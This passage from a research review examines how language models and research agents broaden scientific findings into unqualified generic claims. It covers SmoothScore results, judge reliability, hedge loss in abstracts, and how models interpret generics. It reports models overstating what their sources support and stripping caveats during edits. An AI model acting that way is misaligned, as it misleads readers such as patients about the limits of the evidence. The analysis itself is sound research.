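3. List the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance.
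4. Sort the evidence from both searches by aspect, so that the judge can compare findings on the same point.
5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison, cause or confidence, keeping the general direction |
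| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or say that the evidence is mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

One report predicted that reinforcement learning, especially where a program can check the model's answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training models to reason. The two searches found 61 items of evidence for this claim and 77 that contradicted or limited it, but the judge is instructed not to score by count. The judge gave the claim a 2, reasoning that a method can become mainstream even if it works poorly where no program can check the answers, so the report only needed to mention that limit.

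### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems: four general models with web search (OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5); Google's Gemini Deep Research; and two open systems, DR Tulu and QUEST. The systems answered 125 questions from four collections, and the judge scored 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports. Each range below gives a system's lowest and highest results across the collections.

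| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

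Even for the best systems, more than a fifth of conclusions needed a material correction. Most flagged conclusions scored 3, meaning their general direction was defensible once someone restored a missing limit. Scores of 5 were rare, though they reached 7% for QUEST on one collection.

The number of documents cited does not seem to explain Gemini's worse scores. Gemini's reports cited 31 to 49 documents on average, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna's, and searching more documents gives more chances to find an objection. But within systems, the correlation between the number of documents a report cited and its score was almost zero (0.03).

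The percentages apply to difficult, open-ended questions. From two of the collections, the researchers kept only the 35 of 167 questions that required synthesizing the literature and had no single right answer. More than half of the 125 questions came from a collection about current AI research, so the results provide little evidence about medicine.

The wording of a question may also affect smoothing. The researchers noticed more of it when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because agents dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Broad requests for an overview also seemed to produce more smoothing, as agents generalized from one finding to a whole topic. The researchers don't give separate scores for these types of question.

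### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions using the same rules as the judge, GPT-5, without knowing which system had produced each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

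Two scores within one point of each other can still disagree on whether a conclusion counts as materially smoothed, because the cutoff falls between 2 and 3. The first researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high. The shares in the table could therefore be too high, although GPT-5 may also have missed some conclusions that a person would flag. Both human scorers had helped design the method, and independent scorers might have agreed less.

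The choice of judge changes the numbers a good deal. These are the average scores for the three systems in the human check.

| Scorer | GPT Luna 5.6 | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

GPT-5 rated Luna more favourably than the researcher did and the other two systems less favourably, which could reflect favouritism because OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and Luna. However, judges from Google and Anthropic put the three systems in the same order, with an even larger gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research. The order is therefore fairly secure, at least for these three. The size of the gap is uncertain, since it was 0.75 points in the researcher's ratings and 1.33 in GPT-5's. The averages also rest on only about 24 conclusions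 per system.

A further check tested whether the evidence that SmoothScore collects improves reports. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their own reports, and GPT-5 graded the results against criteria that experts had written for each question. Revising without new material raised the grades by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet. Revising with the SmoothScore evidence raised them by 4.4 and 12.0 points. The two searches evidently find material that a good answer needs, but this doesn't show whether the scores from 1 to 5 are correct.

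### What the scores reveal about generics

Of the three recurring patterns that Singha Roy and colleagues describe, scope expansion is the closest to turning a finding into a generic. In one example, a report stated that models based on self-attention, a way of relating all parts of an input to each other, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. The claim, which scored 4, was based on evidence that some image models of this type had needed less computing power in particular comparisons. Such models often have at least as many parameters as the alternatives, and they can overfit more when training data is scarce.

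Claude Sonnet 5 produced another example when it compared two ways of training language models. It wrote that reinforcement learning "generalizes" to new variants of a task, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, "tends to memorize training data". The cited documents partly supported this, but they also contained direct evidence that fine-tuning can generalize and sometimes does better, and that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the reward, the starting model and the available computing power. This claim also scored 4, because it consists of two generics that leave out the conditions, as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" does.

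In the other two patterns, the scope may not change. "Unsupported composition" joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report recommended three techniques for speeding up a model and said that together they would keep delays under control, though the evidence covered each technique only separately. "Premature closure" is overconfident wording. A claim that one innovation "fundamentally resolves" a problem scored 5 because the evidence showed only that it reduces the problem.

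The researchers don't report how many conclusions fit each pattern, so the share of smoothing that involves a generic is unknown. Two claims by Luna show how much the score can differ from a count of generics. Luna wrote that LIMO, a method for training models to reason, "appears stronger" than a rival on standard tests. This claim is hedged and concerns one named method, but it scored 4 because the two research teams had run their tests differently. In a later experiment, when Luna had the full documents and instructions to be careful, it wrote that useful parts of a network "should be protected from destructive updates". That claim scored 1, although Peters and Chin-Yee would code it as generalized because it is a recommendation.

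The scoring rules also don't specify whether a plain generic such as "X works" allows exceptions. Under these rules, one sound counterexample defeats "X always works" but not "X generally works", and isolated failures don't count against "X can work". GPT-5, as the judge, has to interpret plain generics without a rule, and a judge that reads them more strictly would give the same reports higher scores.

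SmoothScore compares a conclusion with everything the report cites, so its standard falls between fidelity to one source and warrant by all the available evidence. Suppose one cited paper concludes that "the drug improves memory" and another found no effect. A report that copies the first paper's conclusion and ignores the second paper should score badly, even though it hasn't broadened any claim. The results are therefore good evidence that research agents overstate what their sources jointly support, but only suggestive evidence that the agents turn quantified findings into generics.

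### Essays

Fomsgaard and colleagues (2026) found that model-written argumentative essays were more generic than human ones. An essay written from general knowledge has no source to compare its claims with, so this finding is about how models write by default rather than broadening in the strict sense. The same model could still write in a generic style when summarising a source.

In essays, model-written arguments can also be more hesitant than human ones. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that 24.0% of model-written texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 8.0% and 2.7% in two groups of human-written texts. One sceptical interpretation in the paper is that models may have learned phrases such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern and use them even when the evidence is clear. If so, an essay can make many confident generic claims and still end by leaving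 the question open.

Something similar may happen when people write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. They report that heavy use of the model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. However, only access was randomized, and participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so heavy use may not have caused all of the increase.

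The same researchers also tested editing, which is closer to summarising because there is an original text to preserve. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's feedback. Even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections, the edits changed the meaning. One student had written that since the perks don't outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit made the claim more certain by removing "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits", so the argument no longer made sense. Finally, it added a condition, that America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

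Another edit removed an attribution. The student had written that supporters of self-driving cars "argue that they reduce the rate of accidents". In a general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that autonomous vehicles "promise to reduce crash rates", which presents nearly the same generic claim as the writer's own view. This change is not among the five described at the start, but it could matter just as much in a research summary, for instance if a hypothesis that the researchers only discuss becomes something they assert.

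These are single examples from fairly small models. The study mainly measures how far an edit moves an essay's position in a mathematical representation of meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models moved essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. Because this measure can't distinguish a broader claim from a narrower one, the study shows that models alter meaning but not how often they broaden claims.

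### Have hedges disappeared from scientific abstracts?

Hedges have become rarer in machine learning papers since researchers started using language models, as we would expect if models remove words like "perhaps" when they edit. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collected 44,946 papers published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, divided them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and counted words such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts.

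| Words per 1,000 | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("may", "suggest") | 1.88 | 1.45 | −22.8% |
| Assertive words ("show", "prove") | 9.29 | 9.25 | −0.4% |

The fall in hedging is statistically clear, but hedges were already rare. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

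Jang and colleagues argue that this pattern fits models that strip out caution, because they would expect assertive words to increase as well if researchers had simply become bolder. They also found that stock phrases had become far more common. For example, "recent advancements in" appeared 9.5 times as often after adjusting for the larger number of papers. Hedges fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline.

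The phrases are good evidence that authors used models in writing many of the later abstracts. The argument from assertive words is weaker, because authors who want to sound more confident can delete "may" without adding "prove". The list of assertive words also includes "achieve" and "outperform", which machine-learning researchers need to report results whatever their tone.

There is also a problem of size. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that share applies to the later papers, and that all other authors went on hedging at the old rate. The rate in the modified abstracts, *h*, would then have to satisfy:

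`0.775 × 1.88 + 0.225 × h = 1.45`

The solution is about zero, so models would have had to delete nearly every hedge in the abstracts they modified. If they had modified half of the abstracts, they would still have had to remove 46% of the hedges. That is more than the share of findings that models made more certain when they rewrote abstracts for Belem and colleagues, though the two measures differ. Machine-learning researchers may well use models more than other computer scientists do, and light edits wouldn't count as substantial. Even so, models probably don't account for the whole fall.

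An older decline in hedging could account for some of the change Jang and colleagues found. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, cites a study of 2,652 articles from the journal *Science* in which hedging declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers linked that decline to a more promotional style of writing. Jang and colleagues compared two periods and didn't test whether hedging was already falling within the first. They acknowledge that models were adopted gradually, that they didn't adjust for changes in topic or length, and that their conclusions apply only to machine learning and language processing. Hedge counts also measure how certain claims sound rather than how broadly they apply.

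### Are abstracts bolder than the papers behind them?

Agents and chatbots often see only a paper's abstract, because the full text is behind a paywall. If the abstract states the main result more strongly than the rest of the paper, a faithful summary of it will be overconfident. Thelwall tested this with articles from eight journals published by MDPI, covering fields from agronomy to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read each article and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each stated the main result. The analysis included the 14,149 articles that had all three ratings.

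In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in all three sections. An earlier study of Spanish business journals, done without language models, gives some support to the result for conclusions, since it found more hedging in discussions than in conclusions.

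No person checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that the model's interpretation of the wording is what matters, because users will receive that interpretation. This is reasonable if the question is how a model interprets an abstract. But the model was given the whole article at once, and it may have rated discussions lower because discussions are usually cautious, rather than because of their wording. Giving it each section separately, without the heading, would test this. Only one model rated the articles, and it wrote no summaries, so the overconfidence that Thelwall warns about is a prediction.

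The finding seems to contradict Grawitch's argument that abstracts are unusually restrained, as well as the higher share of generalized claims in full medical articles than in medical abstracts. But both patterns can hold, because a discussion section is long enough to include a sweeping statement about patients in general and several paragraphs of caveats. Such an article will look broader than its abstract if the measure is whether any generalized claim appears, but more cautious if the measure is the overall strength of its main result. Journals also differ in how narrow they ask conclusions to be.

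Missing caveats matter more for an agent than missing generalizations. An agent that reads only abstracts could repeat each one accurately and still write a report that leaves out the limits SmoothScore finds, because those limits may appear only in the full texts.

### Simplified versions

Simplifying a text gives a model a legitimate reason to drop detail, so we might expect plain-language summaries to omit the limits of a finding more often than ordinary summaries do, but researchers have mostly measured other things. *ReLay* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written plain-language summaries of health research matched human ones, and sometimes beat them, on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. A summary could be readable and informative while omitting the patient group, and only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for these summaries.

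For *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o mini simplify summaries of computer-science papers for scientists from other fields. Readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified texts and were told to preserve the strength and scope of the claims.

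The published examples show small changes in both directions. One paper described a dictionary for computer programs as "not suitable" for generating sentences directly. GPT-4o mini wrote that using it this way "is not easy", which makes a limitation sound like an inconvenience, and the expert changed it back. In another example, the model kept a score of 86.6% and the restriction to sentences of up to 40 words, but it called the score "accuracy", a different measure from the one in the source, and added that the system "performed quite well".

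Im and Färber didn't count such changes, so we can't tell from the examples how common they are. But the examples do show why automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for counting. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the 47 simplified texts averaged 0.99 against their sources. The experts' versions averaged 0.90, even though it was the experts who were trying to preserve the claims.

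Developers sometimes instruct a model to remove limits from findings. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system built for a competition in simplifying scientific text. Its developers prompted the model to remove confidence intervals and risk ratios, keep the numbers of studies and participants, and replace "RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) with "studies". Suppose a review reports that a drug reduced mortality in 12 RCTs with 8,000 participants, with a risk ratio of 0.95, meaning 5% fewer deaths. Under these rules, the simplified version would be "the drug reduced death in 12 studies with 8,000 people". Readers could no longer tell a 5% reduction from a 50% one, or know that the trials were randomised. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, the sentence would still count as restricted.

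## How do language models themselves interpret generics?

Language models accept generics for some of the same reasons people do, but their acceptance depends most on whether they rate the statement as true. In reasoning tests, they often treat a generic as covering every member of a kind. Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday sentences about things like ducks and lions. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's interpretation of generics affects how often it broadens scientific findings.

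### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

*Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in earlier experiments accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of trials, and on almost a fifth even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. A model that makes the same mistake is therefore behaving much like a person.

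Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested for overgeneralization in BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that predict missing words. One test item was "___ lions have manes", which is true if the missing word is "male". BERT's five most probable words were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many", in that order. RoBERTa ranked "some" first, then "most" and "all".

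Ralethe and Buys treated any of six quantifiers near the top of a model's list of words for the blank as a sign of overgeneralization. Allaway and colleagues object that "some" shouldn't count, since some ducks do lay eggs. The scoring also makes it hard to judge the proposed remedy, which was to train the models further on facts about animals. This training moved quantifiers down the list, which counted as an improvement. But for the sentence about lions having manes, BERT's new first choice was "mountain", and mountain lions don't have manes. For "___ lions are animals", where "all" is correct, the retrained models ranked "all" only fourth and fifth. The models may have learned to put fewer quantifiers in the blank without learning which ones make the sentence true.

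In a second test, the models learned to separate generics from other sentences and then classified false quantified sentences such as "most lions have manes". They labelled at least 90% of these as generics. However, the non-generic sentences in their training were about individuals, such as "a pitbull mauled a child", so the models may have learned to call any statement about a whole group a generic, whatever quantifier it contained.

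Allaway and colleagues tested a wider range of models and counted only the step from a generic to a universal claim as overgeneralization. They first generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics. For "birds can fly", a sparrow is an example and a penguin is an exception. The models still overgeneralized, and mentioning exceptions didn't entirely stop them.

The same researchers also tested whether models apply a generic to an individual. People told that birds can fly and that Polly is a bird usually conclude that Polly can fly, but they may revise that conclusion after hearing about a counterexample, such as Bob, a penguin who can't fly. The models drew the same initial conclusion but revised it less consistently. According to Abassy and colleagues, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found that models often changed their judgments after seeing examples that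 were irrelevant or even supported the generic.

### Default reasoning

Polly's case is an example of default reasoning, in which a general rule supports a conclusion that further information can override. Logicians call such a conclusion defeasible. "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support "Tweety flies", but anyone who learns that Tweety is a penguin should withdraw that conclusion. If "birds fly" meant "all birds fly", the conclusion would follow with certainty.

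Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of defeasible reasoning with generics, with about 20 versions of each. In one item, the model reads "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license", and has to say whether we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult. GPT-4 gave the expected answer, yes, while Mixtral 8x7B answered no. In another pattern, two rules conflict. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both, so nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist.

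Several leading models did well when they answered directly, but asking them to reason step by step usually made them less accurate. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by about 11% on average, though the effect varied widely. Most of the 28 models either failed to separate defeasible conclusions from strictly logical ones or treated generics as universal statements.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken took the correct answers from experts in logic, but ordinary people resist some of the inferences those experts accept. Plenty of adults don't drive, so a model that refuses to conclude that Mary is a child may be using sensible background knowledge. Its answer still counts as an error because the test is meant to measure reasoning from the given sentences alone. The finding about universal statements is more relevant to science, where "the drug lowers blood pressure" can be true even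 if many patients don't respond.

### Which quantifier comes closest?

A model's answers to questions can depend on small changes in the wording of a prompt, and on the training that turns the model into an assistant. Some researchers therefore look at the probabilities a model assigns to words. Their usual measure is surprisal, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the text. A model that is sensitive to quantifiers should assign higher surprisal to "few tigers have stripes" than to "most tigers have stripes".

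Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024) looked for such sensitivity using very short sentences with "all", "most", "some", "few" or "no", and did not find it. As they acknowledged, the measure may have been too crude. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, got the same negative result when they measured the surprisal of whole sentences. They did find sensitivity when they measured only the words after the verb, which name the property:

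`surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | everything before it)`

Here *n* is the number of words in the property. (Models process pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.) The researchers put "all", "most" and "some" in turn before a generic, and the quantifier that gives the lowest surprisal is the closest fit. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.20 after "all tigers have", 0.25 after "most tigers have" and 0.10 after "some tigers have". With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 1.61, 1.39 and 2.30, so "most" fits best.

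To check the method, the researchers removed the quantifiers from sentences that people had written and tested whether the method could recover them. The original quantifier was the most frequent choice for each type of sentence. They then applied the method to natural generics, using three sizes of the Mistral model.

| Closest quantifier | Share of generics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 40% | "Omnivores eat both plants and animals." |
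| Most | about 40% | "People adapt to total blindness." |
| Some | about 18% | "Plastics bind heavy metals." |

In a larger collection of generics, the share for "some" was 23%. The researchers conclude that almost one in five generics makes only a weak generalization, and that most of these don't describe anything dangerous or striking. The generic about mosquitoes and malaria is therefore less unusual than the philosophical literature might suggest.

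The 40% for "all" is harder to interpret. Omnivores eat both plants and animals by definition, so "all" is correct for them, but other sentences in this group may reflect the same overgeneralization that people show with ducks. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues say that more detailed labels would be needed to separate the two cases. The method also offers only three choices, so a generic that best fits "many" has to be assigned to one of those three.

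Abassy and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. In almost every case, the generics that best fitted "all" had the highest prevalence, and those that best fitted "some" had the lowest. But when the plain generic was also an option, it gave the lowest surprisal for only 2% to 24% of sentences, even though people had written all of them without a quantifier. The lack of context may partly explain this. In the 2024 experiment, adding about one sentence of preceding text made the method about 20% more accurate at recognising generics, while random text from other documents didn't help.

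*Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) argues, against the standard view in linguistics, that generics don't encode quantities, even if every generic has a closest quantifier. The researchers used model probabilities to compare thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about the meanings of quantifiers, so the method can evidently detect that kind of meaning. But they also showed that generics and their quantified counterparts behave differently in text.

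The argument infers what sentences mean from how people use them, but expressions with nearly the same meaning can be used differently. For example, "doctor" and "physician" tend to occur in different kinds of text. Linguists who believe in the silent operator Gen could also reply that it was never supposed to match "all" or "most", so a mismatch with spoken quantifiers doesn't show that Gen is absent. If the 2026 conclusion is right, though, "dulaglutide is effective" states no percentage, and readers supply their own.

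### What makes a model accept a generic?

Abassy and colleagues gave twelve models the rating task that Ryu and colleagues had given to people. Six were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were larger models that answer directly, including GPT-4.1. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, reason before they answer. The models rated Ryu and colleagues' 84 generics and 732 natural ones from the 2024 collection for acceptability, prevalence and cue validity.

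For people, prevalence matters less when cue validity is high. Across four versions of the analysis, 43 of the 48 estimates for the models were in the same direction, though only 14 were statistically significant. None was significant in the opposite direction. Noise probably explains some of the weakness of the effect, because each model gave a single whole number, while the human figures average many people's answers. When the researchers averaged the prevalence and cue-validity ratings of similar models, seven of the twelve models showed a significant effect on the natural generics.

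Still, these two factors explained only 3% to 42% of the variance in ratings of the 64 sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, depending on the model, compared with 55% for people. Abassy and colleagues therefore tested four more factors, two of them from psychology. Prasada's account emphasises whether the property is characteristic of the kind, and Leslie's emphasises whether it is striking or dangerous.

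The other two came from the small models' explanations. The researchers had these models explain their reasoning before rating a sentence, then compared the words in 549 explanations that ended in rejection with those in 834 that ended in acceptance. "Incorrect", "misleading" and "implies all" were typical of rejections, while "correct" and "known" were typical of acceptances. These differences suggested factuality (whether the statement is accurate) and overreach (whether it claims more than is warranted).

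Models more readily accepted generics about characteristic properties. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all models rated being right-handed as uncharacteristic of Canadians. For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained 3–24% of the variance on the 64 sentences, and adding the two psychological factors raised this to 33–50%. On natural generics, the effect of characteristic properties was consistent but small.

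The characteristic ratings are uncertain for some models. A model that draws Prasada's distinction should rate laying eggs as more characteristic of ducks than having a radio is of cars, even after adjusting for prevalence. Seven of the twelve models reliably did this for sentences of these two types, but the difference was not statistically significant in the other five. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) had earlier found that models largely failed to draw this distinction once prevalence was held constant.

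Danger had almost no effect on whether the models accepted a generic. Every model rated the dangerous or remarkable properties as the most striking, but none was more willing to accept generics about them, even when the properties were rare. This goes against Leslie's account of human judgment, though the recent experiments with people also found a smaller effect of danger than earlier ones did.

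Danger may affect how strongly a model interprets a generic even if it doesn't affect whether the model accepts it. In the 2024 work, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that "all" was the closest quantifier for negative stereotypes of social groups, while "most" was closest for positive ones. The pattern for negative stereotypes also appeared with invented groups, as in "craguils are murderers". This may be because abusive generalizations often use "all", so the word makes an insult easier to predict.

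Factuality had the largest weight in almost every model. On the natural generics, adding factuality and overreach to the four psychological factors often doubled the variance explained. Factuality and overreach could also explain almost everything that the psychological factors explained, because the models gave higher factuality ratings to statements about common or characteristic properties. Prevalence therefore matters mostly because it affects whether a model rates the statement as accurate.

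This result is less informative than it sounds, because asking whether "mosquitoes carry malaria" is accurate is close to asking whether it is acceptable, and we would expect the answers to agree. Abassy and colleagues point out that models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had rated as accurate, so the two ratings do differ. But factuality doesn't explain why "mosquitoes carry malaria" counts as accurate when only a few mosquitoes are infected. Nobody has collected people's answers to the factuality question, so the study can't show that models depend on truth more than people do.

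The models agreed that most engineers are male, yet they rated the generic "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching, and rejected it more strongly than Ryu and colleagues' equation predicts. People also resist this sentence more than the equation predicts. Here the models required more than a simple majority, perhaps because the sentence is about a social group.

### Shifting the judgment inside the model

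Correlations between ratings can't show which factors a model uses to reach a judgment. Abassy and colleagues therefore intervened in the six small models while they were reading. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called a hidden state. We can picture each hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the hidden states while the model reads questions about each factor.
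2. Use regression to find the direction in which the states change as the rating for one factor rises and the other ratings stay the same.
3. Have the model read a question about whether a generic is acceptable, and push its hidden state at one layer along that direction.
4. Measure the change in the expected rating, which is the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities.

The researchers also pushed the states in a random direction as a control. In a second version, they swapped positions between sentences, for example giving sentences in the lowest quarter for factuality the positions of those in the highest quarter, and vice versa. The swaps test differences of a size that occurs between real sentences, whereas a push can be larger than any natural difference.

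The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models, in points on the scale from −3 to +3. Each swap figure is the change for sentences moved up minus the change for those moved down.

| Factor | Push | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +0.59 to +2.50 | +0.05 to +1.79 |
| Prevalence | +0.47 to +1.82 | +0.11 to +0.72 |
| Cue validity | +0.30 to +1.81 | +0.04 to +0.58 |
| Characteristic property | +0.18 to +1.52 | 0.00 to +0.40 |
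| Striking property | +0.22 to +0.51 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| Overreach | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random direction | −0.09 to +0.11 | 0.00 to +0.02 |

Pushing the models towards overreach lowered acceptance in all six, which suggests that the directions reflect what the questions were about. Most of the factor questions used the same scale as the acceptability question, so if the overreach direction only represented "give a high number", pushing towards it would have raised acceptance.

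Striking properties again had little effect at realistic sizes. Factuality had the largest effect in five of the six models when the researchers swapped positions, but no clear effect in Gemma 2 9B. The comparison somewhat favours factuality, because the researchers report every factor at the layer where pushing along the factuality direction worked best. The other factors might have had larger effects at other layers. The experiment covers only small models and sentences without context, so it doesn't show whether a large model reading a whole abstract works the same way.

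### Accepting a generic and writing one

A model that rates "ducks lay eggs" can only draw on what it learned in training, but when it summarises a trial, it should base the breadth of its claims on the source. Judging generics well therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, and may even make one less likely. If a model produces generics when it rates them as true, we would expect it to broaden well-established findings more often than new ones.

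Researchers could check this by replacing the drug's name with an invented one, as suggested earlier for testing judges. If the model broadened claims more often with the real name, that would suggest its knowledge of the drug affects the wording. Equal rates would suggest another cause, perhaps habits of phrasing. Such habits could lead a model to overuse generics without interpreting them at all. In the MGEN collection, which Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues drew from text used to train language models, plain generics outnumber sentences with any of eleven quantifiers by more than three to one.

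It is also unclear how a model that treats generics as universal claims would behave. If "the drug stops migraine attacks" means that it always does, a careful model should avoid the sentence when only 30% of patients improved. The small models' explanations are consistent with this, since "implies all" was a typical reason for rejection. The risk may be greater when a user asks a follow-up question about a summary that already contains the generic. A model that interprets its own "the drug is effective" as covering everyone could tell a particular patient to expect relief. The tests with Tweety and Polly involve the same inference from a kind to an individual, but nobody seems to have tried it with a model's own summary of a trial.

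In the survey of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, the models' ratings of generics poorly predicted which wording they chose, which is one reason for caution. Comparing published results won't settle the matter, because the studies share almost no models. None of the twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested is among the ten whose summaries Peters and Chin-Yee coded, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested only one of those ten, LLaMA 2 70B. Running Kirkpatrick and Sterken's reasoning test on the other nine would be an easy first step, but with only ten models, a correlation between the test and summary results would have to be above about 0.63 to reach statistical significance.

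An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could shift an open model's hidden states along the overreach or factuality direction while it summarises abstracts, then count how many claims it broadens. If shifting them towards overreach made the summaries narrower, that would be direct evidence that the same internal judgment affects both tasks.

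## What causes the broadening, and what reduces it?

The best-supported remedy is to give a model the full text of its sources and tell it to state the limits of each result. In one experiment, this more than halved the share of conclusions that needed a material correction. A general request for accuracy is less reliable, and in an earlier experiment it led most models to broaden more findings. The causes are less clear, because nobody seems to have run experiments that would separate the main explanations.

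### Imitation of human writing

Models learn from text full of generic claims, so they may describe findings the way people do. Chin-Yee told Healthcare in Europe that overgeneralization is common in science writing and that it's no surprise when models trained on such writing reproduce it.

If imitation is the cause, a model should move every summary towards the usual style of its training text, broadening cautious abstracts and narrowing some bold ones. LLaMA 2 70B fits this pattern in the counts from Peters and Chin-Yee. It raised the number of generalized texts in medicine and slightly lowered it in general science. But GPT-4 Turbo raised the number in both fields, and Claude 2 hardly changed it in either.

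Imitation also does not easily explain why models differ so much. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the findings of about five times as many medical abstracts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, although their developers probably used much of the same public text. Differences in later training presumably account for some of that gap.

Researchers could directly test whether imitation contributes to the broadening by training two copies of a small model on the same papers, with the results left in the past tense for one copy and rewritten as generics for the other. If it does, the copy trained on generics should broaden findings more when both summarise new abstracts.

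### Preference training

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged or very precise ones, and that preference training teaches models to give such answers. If so, a model should broaden more findings after preference training than before it. They cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback left models overconfident or less able to hedge, but those studies didn't test research summaries. No published study appears to have counted generics or hedges in one model's research summaries before and after preference training.

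The closest recent evidence is about word choice. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people like the words that models probably learned to overuse from human feedback. Participants chose the versions with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Training can amplify a preference this slight. In a common mathematical account of preference training, the odds that a model uses a favoured wording change like this:

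`odds after = odds before × e^(r ÷ β)`

Here *r* is how much higher the favoured wording scores, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.096. With *β* at 0.1, the odds of the favoured wording rise by a factor of 2.6, so a wording that the model used 30% of the time would appear 53% of the time. If raters liked "the drug works" only slightly more than a version that stated the finding's limits, models could still end up using it more often. However, the experiment didn't test wordings that differed in scope, and participants tended to reject versions that contained "nuanced", so raters don't reward every habit of this kind.

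Another result doesn't fit the idea that training discourages caution. During preference training, a reward model often scores answers in place of a person. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models come to favour harmful answers, found that one model's scores rose with the length of an answer (a correlation of 0.34) but had almost no link to the number of hedges (0.07). After further training on pairs in which the better answer was longer and more hedged, the correlation with hedges rose to 0.26. At least in this case, the training examples determined how strongly scores were correlated with hedging, so developers could perhaps also train a reward model to give higher scores to answers that state limits.

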